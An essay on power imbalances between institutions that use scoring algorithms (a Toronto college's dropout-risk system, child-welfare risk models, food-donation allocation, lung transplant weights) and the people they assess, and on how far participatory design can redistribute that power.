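# Power imbalances among the stakeholders of algorithms, and whether participatory design can reconcile them

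## The assessors, the assessed and what power means here

Colleges, welfare offices, child-protection agencies and employers use algorithms to judge people. The software takes records about a person and returns a score or a category, such as "likely to drop out" or "worth an interview", and someone acts on the result. The assessing institution is the body that commissions or uses the algorithm. The people assessed are those it scores or sorts, not the staff who read the scores. All of them are stakeholders, a term that covers anyone who builds, buys, uses or is affected by an algorithm, however much power they have.

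In participatory design, the people who will use a system or live with its results help decide what it will be. Supporters hope this can give the people assessed a real say. Others doubt that a design process can do much about the power imbalance between a college and an applicant, or a welfare office and a claimant, and some think the remedy lies outside design.

### A college that scores its students

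McConvey and Guha (2024), in *This is not a data problem*, studied one assessing institution, Centennial College, a public college in Toronto. Over four months in 2023 they interviewed 33 people there, from vice-presidents to students. The college was using predictive models for three purposes. Two were enrolment forecasts, which informed budgets, staffing and room planning. The third was estimating each student's chance of graduating, using the Early Alert System, which went live in the 2022–23 academic year.

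Applicants have a score before they register, and the college recalculates it every semester as grades, registrations and tuition payments come in. Success advisers, who each look after a cohort of students, see only a colour. Red means high risk and the most support, followed by yellow and green. The latest version counted the bottom quarter of predicted probabilities as "at risk", and the college had no other definition of the term. Because this cut-off is relative, a quarter of students would fall under it however well the whole year was doing.

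One data scientist built the models in DataRobot, a commercial tool that cleans the data, fills in missing values, tries many algorithms and recommends one. The scientist could not see the details of the chosen algorithm, could change little except the list of inputs, and would say only that its accuracy was "more than half". Nobody else reviewed whether that was good enough. The team did no bias checks beyond any the platform ran automatically, though a director on the advising side trusted that the data team was checking for bias.

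Students did not know the system existed, so they could not contest the colour it gave them. Access to personal outreach, free counselling and academic support depends on that colour. The student with most to lose may therefore be one the model wrongly marks green, who never hears from an adviser.

McConvey and Guha describe all this as a cycle that begins with money. Public funding fell from 54% to 32% of Ontario colleges' income in a decade, the province froze tuition for domestic students, and colleges recruited students abroad to make up the difference. Under that pressure, managers turned to data to ration staff and find revenue. The models then increased demand for more data, because the platform was automated and adding inputs was the only way to improve them. One manager-level account described the inputs as "everything we can find", and activity logs from the online learning system,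 which record logins and video views, were to be added next.

Collecting more data means watching students more closely, and it also shifts power within the college. Because the data team is part of the business division, that division gains influence over what counts as evidence about teaching. Identifying a struggling student used to be a matter between student and professor, but the business division now runs the process and professors contribute only grades. The institution gains power and uses it to seek further savings and revenue, which starts the cycle again.

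The evidence gets weaker along this chain. The early links rest on managers' and analysts' descriptions of their own work, while the activity logs were still only planned. McConvey and Guha did not examine the model or its data for bias, so their claim that it deepens existing inequities is reasonable but untested. They also expect students to change their behaviour to avoid a bad category, which is hard to reconcile with students not knowing that the categories exist. Four months is also too short to observe a full cycle.

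The study also covers only one site, where McConvey was a full-time employee. This may have helped her get access and may have affected what colleagues told her. Only four of the 33 interviewees were students, and the paper quotes none of them. It is much better evidence of how staff build and use a scoring system than of what it is like to be scored.

Financial pressure on the college has grown since. Global News reported in *Toronto college joins list of schools making cuts amid international student cap* (2025) that Centennial was suspending enrolment in 49 full-time programmes after Canada capped international student numbers. More pauses and staff cuts followed within months, according to CP24's *Centennial College trims more programs, staff amid enrolment and funding woes* (2025). If the cycle is right, cuts on that scale should have pushed the college towards more scoring. A return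 visit could test this.

### Who can do what

In this case, "stakeholder" covers a buyer, a builder, front-line staff and the people assessed. They differ in whether they can set the goal, hold the data, appeal or leave.

The buyer, the student experience division, commissioned the Early Alert System and so formally set its goal. In practice, the builder determined much of that goal by choosing the inputs and deciding how accurate the system needed to be. The division's director said that if something was wrong with the algorithm, "we can't do anything without them". *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) describes a related problem, in which those who set an algorithm's goals have less power than they should, while its day-to-day users have, in some sense, too much and struggle to use it. Centennial's advisers had little of this power but still struggled,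 because they received a colour and had to work out for themselves why a student was red.

The central data office held the data, and even a staff member whom colleagues considered "a data person" did not know everything the college collected. One academic school got tired of waiting and built its own dashboard, an option open to staff with a budget but not to students.

An appeal needs someone to receive it, and interviewees could not say who owned the data or was responsible for the score. Ontario's newest digital rules do not fill this gap. Regulations that took effect in July 2026 require colleges to assess their cyber security and report serious incidents, according to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page. Only school boards must notify students when an outside application receives their data, and the province's directive on responsible AI covers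 ministries and provincial agencies. The act does allow transparency requirements for AI to be set by regulation (OECD, 2026).

The remaining option for students is to leave. Departures in large numbers matter a great deal to an Ontario college because student fees are most of its income, which is why it wants to predict them. One student's departure doesn't have that effect. The student loses a place and a diploma, and the departure is recorded as another example of the outcome the model predicts.

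### Three layers of power

In 1961 the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who got their way on major public decisions in New Haven, Connecticut. He concluded that no single elite ruled the city, because different groups won on different issues. Winning a decision is the most visible layer of power. At Centennial, for example, a dean questioned the habit of collecting ever more data about students, asking "to what end?", while the data team went on training its models on everything available.

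Dahl's critics replied that he had looked only at disputes that reached a decision. Someone who can keep a grievance from coming up doesn't need to win a vote on it. This is agenda power, the power to settle which questions are open for decision. At Centennial, committees rank the data projects every year, and one director said that "if it's not on their list they won't do it". A better example is the question of whether the college itself should change, which nobody seems to have raised. For new students, the three strongest predictors in combination were age, programme and the season of application. The college controls which programmes it offers and when they start. If students who begin in winter fail more often, it could change the winter start, but a red flag leads to action only on the student.

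The political theorist Steven Lukes added a deeper form of power, the power to shape what people want or think they can ask for, so that they never form a grievance. A student who has never heard of the score will not ask to see it. Staff are susceptible to this power too. The advisers had long used their own informal rules for spotting students in trouble, and the model's three predictors surprised them. When the data team told them that ten years of data supported the predictors, the director concluded that "it's hard to argue with that".

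This layer is the hardest to prove, because silence can also mean that people are content. McConvey and Guha give no evidence of what Centennial's students would demand if they knew about the system, and some might be glad of it.

### Human-centred algorithm design

Human-centred algorithm design brings social theory, stakeholders and imagined consequences into the making of algorithms. The researcher Eric Baumer proposed a strategy for each, and *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) turned these strategies into questions for judging published systems.

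Baumer's theoretical strategy uses the behavioural and social sciences to choose an algorithm's inputs and interpret its outputs. Education research, for instance, links contact with faculty to students staying enrolled. A designer who started from that finding would have been unlikely to leave professors out of the Early Alert System.

The participatory strategy involves the people who will use a system and the people it will make decisions about. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) draws on the history of participatory design, which has roots in Scandinavian projects that redesigned workplaces, many of them with trade unions. McConvey and colleagues tested for participation by asking whether stakeholders had a meaningful part in selecting data or in designing, evaluating or implementing the model. Their list of stakeholders includes students, graduates,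 applicants, faculty and counsellors "and/or administration", so, read literally, a project that involved only administrators could pass. The Centennial director called the making of the Early Alert System "collaborative", which may have been true between the two offices. But when asked whether faculty had helped to design it, the data scientist said that the model was one person's work.

In speculative design, designers imagine what could follow from the assumptions they build in. The Early Alert System is meant to direct help, but the same kind of prediction can be used to get rid of people. McConvey and Guha recall that the president of Mount St. Mary's University proposed using predictive analytics to weed out students unlikely to graduate.

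A design team could follow all three strategies without changing who makes the final decision. To check whether that has changed, researchers usually use a scale that is older than the field.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods. In *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Arnstein defined participation as the redistribution of power to people who lack it, and ranked eight kinds by how much citizens determine the outcome.

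| Rung | What happens | One of Arnstein's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use residents to advertise a plan | Residents sign for a new service centre, unaware that it will only refer them to the old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat a complaint as a defect in the person complaining | A father whose baby died after a hospital sent it home gets an invitation to child-care sessions |
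| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A Providence official explains, in technical terms, why four of six playgrounds should go to the white district |
| 4. Consultation | People give views and the institution alone decides | New Haven officials ask 300 residents for a show of hands on a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Residents may advise, and officials keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor people sit on a board where others can outvote them |
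| 6. Partnership | The two sides negotiate, and neither can change the ground rules alone | Philadelphia residents hold five of eleven seats and review every plan before the city council sees it |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold the majority or a veto | Residents of New Haven's Hill district hold eleven of 21 seats and most of the planning money |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern the programme | A community council in Harlem manages a metal foundry |

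Arnstein called the two lowest rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She acknowledged that this ladder is crude, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc and real life might need 150 rungs. She also saw some value in the middle rungs. In Denver, for example, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to work on credit institutions instead. This consultation changed the plan, but the residents had no assurance that it would.

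Arnstein's examples also bear on the deeper layers of power. In New Haven, where Dahl had found power widely spread, residents could vote by a show of hands on each component of a proposal they had no part in drawing up. In survey after survey, poor mothers put playgrounds at the top of their wishes. Arnstein wrote that most of them answered without knowing their options and assumed that a small request stood a better chance. She guessed that they might have answered differently had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. That guess can be checked by telling people their options and asking again.

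About fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because citizens angrily demanded it rather than because officials offered it.

Recent papers on AI also use the ladder. *The Right to AI* (2025) puts users of AI systems at informing or consultation "at best". *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as token participation unless they come with an enforceable right of influence. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) builds its own shorter ladder and stresses how heavily participation depends on people being informed. By that standard Centennial's students were not on the ladder at all, since even on Arnstein's lowest rung officials approach people, typically to seat them on an advisory committee that only rubber-stamps the plan.

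### What "reconcile" could mean

McConvey and Guha observe that researchers have said little about "how to reconcile power imbalances among algorithmic stakeholders". "Reconcile" can mean at least three things here, and a method that achieves one may not achieve another.

Reconciliation can mean that the parties come to want the same thing. At Centennial, they may already agree on the broad goal. The college wants students to graduate, if only because those who leave stop paying fees, and most students presumably want that too. Yet despite this shared goal, no one has told students about the score. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), on algorithms that assign pupils to schools, adds that even when stakeholders agree on a value, it is hard to predict whether a system that supports it in theory will uphold it in practice.

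Reconciliation can mean a fair compromise, where interests stay opposed and each side gives something up. The college might keep the Early Alert System but tell students about it, drop the demographic inputs and let a student dispute a colour. Students would be better off, but they would depend on the college's continued goodwill unless something outside its control held it to the terms.

Or it can mean equal power to decide. Students, or people answerable to them, would then have as much say as the college over what the model predicts, what data it may use and whether it runs at all. Non-deployment, the outcome in which nobody uses the proposed algorithm, would be a real possibility. This is partnership on Arnstein's ladder, and it does not guarantee a particular result. Students with an equal vote might well keep the Early Alert System, since a red flag brings help.

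## Why human-centred algorithm design left power out

McConvey and Guha cited a single paper, from 2022, for their claim that discussion of how to reconcile power imbalances "has been limited". Better support comes from reviews that examined the published algorithms in a field and recorded how researchers built them.

### What the reviews counted

In July 2022, McConvey and colleagues searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and kept 62 papers that proposed algorithms for use in higher education. Three took a participatory approach and two used learning theory, including one that did both. The other 58 did neither. None had a robust speculative design, though three considered what might follow from real use.

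By the reviewers' account, all three participatory papers were about advising students on study pathways, such as which courses to take next (their summary table lists one under student retention instead). Neither of the two admissions papers involved stakeholders in the design. One of them proposed rejecting applicants to a master's programme if a model predicted that they would drop out or fail to find a job. Two of the participatory papers limited participation to a study of users' needs or an evaluation of the finished tool. The third, the only one whose participation the reviewers called robust, worked with academic advisers, who are staff.

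*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in child protection. It covered 50 publications, of which 28 tried to predict the risk of future maltreatment. Only one study had consulted child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs. The two reviews are not strictly comparable, because Saxena and colleagues used only Baumer's theoretical strategy. The lack of involvement they identified was also mainly that of caseworkers, although they called for work with foster parents and foster children too.

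The models' inputs may reveal more about power than the count of participants does, because most of these models could be used to find fault with a family but not with the agency. Thirty publications used a child's traumatic experiences, and 26 used the birth parents' needs and risky behaviour. Two used any information about the agency, and one used any about the caseworker. Yet the same review cites a San Diego County study that traced 70% of children's moves between placements to the system or its policies.

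*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) found that nine of 57 publications examined fairness or bias. Just over half of the models predicted risk, which helps an agency rank people for services but gives it little information about what each person needs.

Guha co-authored all three reviews, and all three apply Baumer's framework, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Still, the counts are simple and anyone could repeat them.

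More recent work makes the same criticism but does not repeat the count. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that human-centred AI concentrates on usability and reliability and does not address who should control the technology or who should benefit from it. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, a paper on systems that recommend things like music and news, similarly argue that traditional human-centred methods leave designers with authority over design and evaluation.

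The field's own plans have the same gap. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), a short agenda for the Computing Research Association, calls for participation in every phase of development and for funders to reward community leadership. It lists conflict between values as a key challenge but does not discuss what happens when one side can overrule the other. This evidence does not show whether the share of participatory papers has risen since 2022.

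### A framework about inclusion

Human-centred algorithm design may have left power out partly because of the problem Baumer set out to solve. As Moon and Guha summarise the framework, it draws attention to how lay people interpret algorithms, and its participatory strategy is meant to bridge the gap between developers and the people affected. Conversation can help a designer and a student understand each other, but they can still disagree about whether the college should score students at all, and the three strategies do not change who makes the final decision.

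The reviews show that the framework's advice on consulting people is vague, but that is a poor explanation for the neglect itself, because researchers who consulted nobody were not misled by it. Baumer published the framework in 2017, after many of the child-welfare systems already existed, and most of the higher-education papers ignored all three of its strategies.

The omission helps explain what the reviewers looked for. They checked whether a project had included people, but not whether those people could have stopped it. Even McConvey and Guha, whose subject is power, end with advice to balance risk scores with measures of students' strengths and to assess students more holistically, both of which a college could do while still making every decision itself.

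### Access to the institution

Researchers who study a child-protection algorithm from inside the agency depend on the agency for records, staff time and permission. This probably affects the questions they ask.

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) observed that earlier participatory work on child welfare algorithms had either collaborated with government agencies or engaged only with government workers. In one such project, from 2019, Anna Brown and colleagues ran workshops with affected families as well as staff, but in partnership with an agency that was developing a risk model. They asked participants about scenarios tied to particular design choices, not about whether the agency should have a model.

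The work that followed the child-welfare review also focused on the agency. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2022) describes four studies. One examines how caseworkers use algorithms, another how algorithms change the organisation and its practice, and two analyse case notes. Case notes can show a lot about the pressures on a family, but they are written from the caseworker's perspective.

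It is only a guess that dependence on agencies caused this pattern. Saxena's stated aim was to improve caseworkers' discretionary judgement, which is reason enough to study caseworkers. The Centennial study also counts against a strong version of the explanation. The college had to give ethics approval and employed one of the researchers, yet the paper sharply criticised it. Access may affect whom researchers talk to more than what they are willing to conclude.

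### One word for unequal parties

Ekstrand and colleagues argue in a footnote that the term "stakeholder" obscures the power relationships that participatory design, in its full form, tries to confront. They offer no evidence for this, and they keep using the word because the literature on recommender systems does.

The reviews supply some of the missing evidence. McConvey and colleagues used a list of stakeholders that a project could satisfy by involving only staff, and the one project whose participation they called robust worked with advisers. Saxena and colleagues praise participatory design for including the people most affected by a system. Their next sentence, however, is about engaging child-welfare workers, and parents who have lost a child to foster care might disagree that workers are the most affected.

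However, people can use the word "stakeholder" without making this mistake. Stapleton and colleagues put "impacted stakeholders" in their title and still distinguished investigated parents from the agencies that investigate them. The word probably makes a shift from one group to another easier to miss, but probably has little effect beyond that.

### What a paper has to prove

Most of the 62 higher-education papers judged their models on performance, usually accuracy. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model should be predicting its target in the first place. A dropout model is accurate if it correctly predicts who drops out, even if students don't want the college to make that prediction.

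Researchers also rarely tested whether the algorithms met the institution's own goal of keeping students enrolled. McConvey and colleagues identified one paper that checked whether the help triggered by predictions improved retention, and it found no evidence of an effect.

In child welfare, choosing what an algorithm should do is partly choosing what the agency is for. Saxena and colleagues found 28 publications that predicted maltreatment, but only two that matched children with foster parents able to meet their needs. Making either kind of model more accurate does not settle which purpose the agency should serve.

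The habit is well documented, but its effect on the treatment of power is not, because the reviews cover only published papers and leave out what editors rejected and what authors never tried. Accuracy also does not always take priority. Saxena and colleagues describe a team that got better predictions from machine learning but returned to a simpler statistical model, which still predicted risk, because its results were easier to explain.

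This is also why adding more measures may not help much. Mihalcea and colleagues want evaluations to balance accuracy with fairness, transparency and the values of affected communities. Including those values could open the system's goal to question, if the communities get to say what their values are. Fairness and transparency don't necessarily do that, because a dropout model can treat every group equally and explain each score even if students would have refused to have it at all.

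Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that participants should contest efficiency as the dominant measure and explore solutions without AI. Not deploying AI would then be an option from the start. However, Gautam does not report a project that tried this.

### From trade unions to workshops

Participatory design began in the late 1970s when, as Elmqvist and colleagues recount, Scandinavian researchers started working with trade unions that feared computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. Pelle Ehn, one of those researchers, later wrote that "we deliberately made the choice of siding with workers and their organisations". Strong unions and legal protections helped by giving employees some power before any designer arrived.

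Later projects kept many of the values but moved away from the unions. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a shift towards the use of computers within organisations, while attention moved from employees to customers and the role of unions changed. They write that power was central to the field until the mid-1990s and that contemporary discussions often overlook it. The research now most often takes place in workshops, where participants and researchers meet on supposedly neutral ground and work with storyboards, mock-ups and simple prototypes.

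According to Stapleton and colleagues, participatory methods became a mainstay of human-computer interaction research as they broadened beyond their Marxist roots. When AI researchers later adopted these methods, many had no clear political aim beyond "democratization", and projects differed widely in whom they involved and what was open for discussion.

These accounts agree that the politics faded, and of the five explanations this one has the best historical support. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the Scandinavian tradition adapting to changes in workplaces and unions. Elmqvist and colleagues point to the dominance of large technology companies and to more dispersed communities, which makes it harder to say who would take the union's role. None of the three accounts shows that North American researchers imported the method and left the politics behind.

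Returning to the roots of participatory design would leave another problem unsolved. The union projects of the 1970s served people who worked with the machines. In a child-protection agency, those people are caseworkers, who have little say over the software but, as Stapleton and colleagues point out, do have power over families. A faithful revival of the 1970s approach could strengthen caseworkers against their managers and do nothing for parents. In that respect, the reviewers who looked for the caseworker's voice were closer to the original tradition than their critics might acknowledge.

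### Studies that start from power

Some researchers have prioritised the people whom algorithms assess. Stapleton and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people, without partnering with an agency. Fourteen participants said they were parents affected by the child-welfare system, and many of the others had worked in it. Two workshops were only for affected parents, to reduce power imbalances within the sessions. The researchers explained how predictive risk models work, then asked participants what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, what was good and bad about the models, and what they would change.

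Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought would perpetuate or worsen existing problems. Instead, they suggested tools to evaluate the agency and its workers, and tools to advise people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, on when not to make a report. They also proposed changes that needed little or no technology.

The sample cannot show how common such opposition is. The researchers recruited about a third of the participants through an organisation for affected parents and found most of the rest through personal and professional contacts. Few participants had grown up in foster care, and former foster children might well see risk prediction differently from parents. Working without an agency freed the researchers to ask whether the models should exist, but it also meant that no agency had agreed to act on the answer.

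Stapleton and colleagues believed theirs was the first study in academic machine learning and human-computer interaction to ask the people involved that question. If they were right, the study shows that researchers did eventually ask, but it is nearly as good evidence that they had neglected the question, because agencies had used risk checklists for decades and machine-learning versions had been spreading since about 2015.

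A later study also asked the people being assessed what they thought. Moon and Guha describe 2023 research in which Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to discuss a homelessness algorithm with caseworkers and unhoused people. Both groups doubted that administrative records were a sound basis for the model and that the outcomes it predicted were good stand-ins for what mattered.

Other work studies power theoretically. In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between economic power, state power and social power, which is people's capacity to act together voluntarily. Balch argues that economic power dominates how organisations develop and use algorithms, so fairness measures, explanations and human oversight do not address the main source of injustice.

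The argument fits some assessing institutions better than others. Balch focuses mainly on large technology companies and treats the state mostly as a regulator and source of funds, but in a welfare office or a child-protection agency, the state does the scoring. Balch also draws on earlier studies of power, including one on how developers and operators of machine-learning systems dominate the people subject to them, so this literature is limited but not absent.

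### Neglect in research and neglect in practice

Most of this evidence concerns what academics publish, not what institutions do. The 62 higher-education papers are proposals. McConvey and colleagues found no evidence that colleges were using the dropout models effectively, and their search could not cover commercial products or systems that colleges build for themselves, such as Centennial's. The child-welfare review is a better guide to practice, since 27 of its 50 publications discussed an actual system and 23 proposed a new one. By 2021, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it.

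Practice could be better than the papers suggest, because public meetings do not appear in a digital library. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that some government agencies have a record of engaging communities about new technology. Practice could also be worse, because an agency that consults nobody has little reason to publish that fact.

The causes probably differ as well. An agency director does not need to report a model's accuracy to publish a paper, and is unlikely to have views on the history of participatory design. Agencies have adopted risk models in response to children's deaths, inconsistent decisions and racial disparities. Under that pressure, a director may leave families out for reasons unrelated to academic habits.

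Homelessness services show how far participation in research can be from power over decisions. Governments in the United States and Canada require communities to run a central system that assesses people and ranks them for help, but leave each community considerable freedom over the tools. Moon and Guha report that London, Ontario, uses AI to predict chronic homelessness, while Toronto uses a triage tool. Local bodies make these decisions, which affect real people. About a quarter of the models in the research literature also allocate scarce housing or services, but they depend on unrealistic assumptions and simulated data. If researchers invited unhoused people to help design one of those simulations, the next literature review would count the paper as participatory, even though the people who took part would still have no say in who gets a bed.

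## The case for giving stakeholders a say in the design

Some researchers have let participants write the rules of an algorithm that a real organisation intended to use. They believe people can settle conflicts over an algorithm fairly if those it affects help decide how it works.

The argument for involving stakeholders begins with the fact that an algorithm needs numbers. A manager can tell staff to be fair and efficient and leave them to work out what that means, but software that sends surplus food to charities has to contain a figure for how much extra driving is justified to reach a poorer neighbourhood. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) point out that optimisation alone cannot supply this figure, and that people who share a principle often disagree about how to put it into practice.

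If somebody has to choose the figure, the people who will live with the result have at least as good a claim to choose it as an engineer does. They know more about their own needs. They may also more readily accept a decision that goes against them if they helped make the rule behind it. Boston never adopted a program for scheduling school start times because the developers, who had tried to reduce racial disparities, overlooked other things that mattered to the community.

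In most consultations, a designer listens to people and then interprets what they said. WeBuildAI replaces that interpretation with software that builds a model of each participant's judgement, and the models vote on every case.

### How WeBuildAI works

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They tended to pick organisations they had used recently, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. This was harder to fix because donors are often in wealthier areas. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but favours better-off neighbourhoods.

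Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donor organisations and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). The researchers first chose eight factors that had come up often in earlier interviews and for which they had reliable data. These included travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food.

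Each participant then spent an hour on 40 to 50 comparisons, each time choosing which of two made-up recipients should get a donation. From these choices the software estimated a weight for each factor, so that adding up the weighted factors would predict what that person would choose. Someone who regularly picked a poorer neighbourhood over a shorter drive would end up with a high weight on poverty.

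In a second session, participants could write their own scoring rule by hand. In a third, they compared the two models without knowing which was which and kept the one that better represented their beliefs. Of the fifteen people who reached the third session, ten kept the model the software had learned and five kept their handwritten rule.

When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With *m* organisations, the one in position *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points, and the organisation with the most points overall comes first. The dispatcher sees the top twelve, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

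All but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and on average they gave 46% of the vote to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They favoured staff because staff run the service and know the whole of it. Even the donors put donors last. The researchers split each group's share evenly among its members. Because there were only three staff, each staff member's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's.

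### What the food-rescue study found

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
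| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and slightly shortened the drives. The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence for participation, because Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with busy people relying on memory, not with an algorithm that staff had designed alone. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality may have come simply from considering every organisation each time. The test was also a simulation, and the researchers had yet to try the system in the field.

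All the participants said that the organisation's openness and its inclusion of several groups made the algorithm seem fairer to them and increased their trust. Eight also became more sympathetic to 412 Food Rescue. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after discovering that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her, but she still thought the algorithm was fair. The participants had chosen to join the study and many had spent months with the researchers, so their opinions are weak evidence of how the algorithm would look to somebody who had not taken part.

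The groups also disagreed less than expected. Every group's model had distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but several gave the recipients' needs as much weight. Some of the conflict was a misunderstanding, which the process cleared up. This benefit depends on people broadly agreeing to begin with, and in a study on selecting student volunteers, participants could not agree on values.

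The people who eat the food, the poorest of those involved, had no vote in this version. Staff at recipient organisations represented them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food generally don't know how it reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them for privacy reasons. Lee and colleagues planned to include them later.

### Who sets the weights and the options

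Much depends on choices made before anyone votes. For example, three groups might rank three options, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third.

| Group | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A | B | C |
| Volunteers | B | C | A |
| Recipients | C | B | A |

If the groups count equally, B wins with 4 points, against 3 for C and 2 for A. If staff instead have a weight of 0.7 and the other two groups 0.15 each, A wins with 1.4 points, against 1.15 for B and 0.45 for C, even though no group has changed its ranking and two of the three ranked A last. When the other two groups split the remaining weight equally, staff need more than 60% for A to win, so the 46% they had in Pittsburgh would not have been enough.

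Changing the list of options can also change the result. With equal weights again and B removed, C beats A by 2 points to 1. If B stays and staff add three options that they rank just below A and everyone else ranks at the bottom, A wins with 11 points, against 10 for B and 9 for C. Whoever sets the weights and the options therefore has power that the vote does not affect.

WeBuildAI let participants set the weights but gave them less say over the options. The researchers picked the eight factors, and 412 Food Rescue had already decided that it wanted an algorithm. The dispatcher also keeps the final choice, which probably puts the project somewhere between placation and partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

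In the United States, for example, a score made of weighted factors has determined each candidate's priority for a donated lung since 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the allocation rules, had asked people to compare pairs of these factors to find out how much each should count. Minutes published by the OPTN (2020) show that the community's weights differed from those of its expert Lung Committee and from those implied by the policy at the time. The committee planned to discuss the differences.

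The score's structure lets the OPTN adjust the weights to reflect what Valapour et al. call the transplant community's "contemporary and collective ethos". In November 2025, the OPTN's board took emergency action to raise the weight on placement efficiency, which is about distance and travel, from 10% to 15%, according to the *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The other weights shrank in proportion, so the weight on expected survival on the waiting list fell from 25% to 23.6%. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the decision went ahead without patient engagement and despite unanimous opposition from the Lung Committee.

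The board changed the weights because a preliminary analysis had found that more lungs were going to patients out of turn since the new score began. HRSA expected the change to improve compliance, and it may be a good policy. But the community's comparisons informed the weights without binding the board, and members of the public were still asking it to reverse the change in July 2026, when the new weights were already in force.

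### Asking better questions

Much of the later research has tried to improve how these projects collect and combine people's views. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) identifies a problem with asking about one case at a time. Someone who wants every part of a city to get its fair share of food can't say which of two pantries should get today's donation without knowing where the rest went. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can erase some priorities of this kind, so no analysis of the answers could recover them. WeBuildAI partly avoids this because two of its factors record how much an organisation has recently received, but participants had no way to ask for a fair division between neighbourhoods.

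Pairwise comparisons can also force people to choose when they are torn, and the software then records a firm preference they don't have. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what they wanted.

Another solution is to ask people about results. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants to compare the overall outcomes of different policies, such as how many patients die waiting and how well patients do after a transplant. Each participant answered about 40 questions. An optimiser then searched for the allocation rules that best satisfied the participants' preferences. Measured by those preferences, the current US policy for hearts achieved 66% of the best result possible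 with hindsight, and the optimised policy achieved 95%.

This suits participants better, because most people have clearer views about deaths than about scoring formulas. It also deals with part of Flanigan and Si's problem, since an outcome describes the whole policy. But someone still has to decide which outcomes go on the list. The 95% measures how well the policy serves the combined preferences of those who took part, so it is reassuring only if they were the right people to ask.

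*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) is a method for dividing a budget among projects that gives participants more control over the set-up. Before the algorithm runs, a committee of citizens agrees on the kinds of impact it cares about, weights each one, and decides how the algorithm should balance individual votes against these shared values. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how their part of the budget was spent. The method is probably the best available answer to the problem of who sets the weights, although somebody still has to choose the committee and the size of the budget.

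Minorities need protection as well, because a majority can outvote them on every question. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) looks for ways of combining votes that guarantee each group a share of influence. If people with the same views make up 24% of voters, the final ranking should agree with theirs on at least 24% of pairs of options. This prevents a group from losing every comparison, but it is a weak guarantee, because a ranking drawn at random would agree with anybody's on about half of all pairs.

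A more basic difficulty is that people's preferences change. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a practitioner who worked on a system for allocating resources described participants who first wanted resources near their own homes. Once they started comparing cases, they wondered whether they should also care about poverty and income. The best algorithm also kept changing as members joined and left. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), based on interviews with 20 people about who should get a kidney, questions whether moral preferences are stable enough to model at all.

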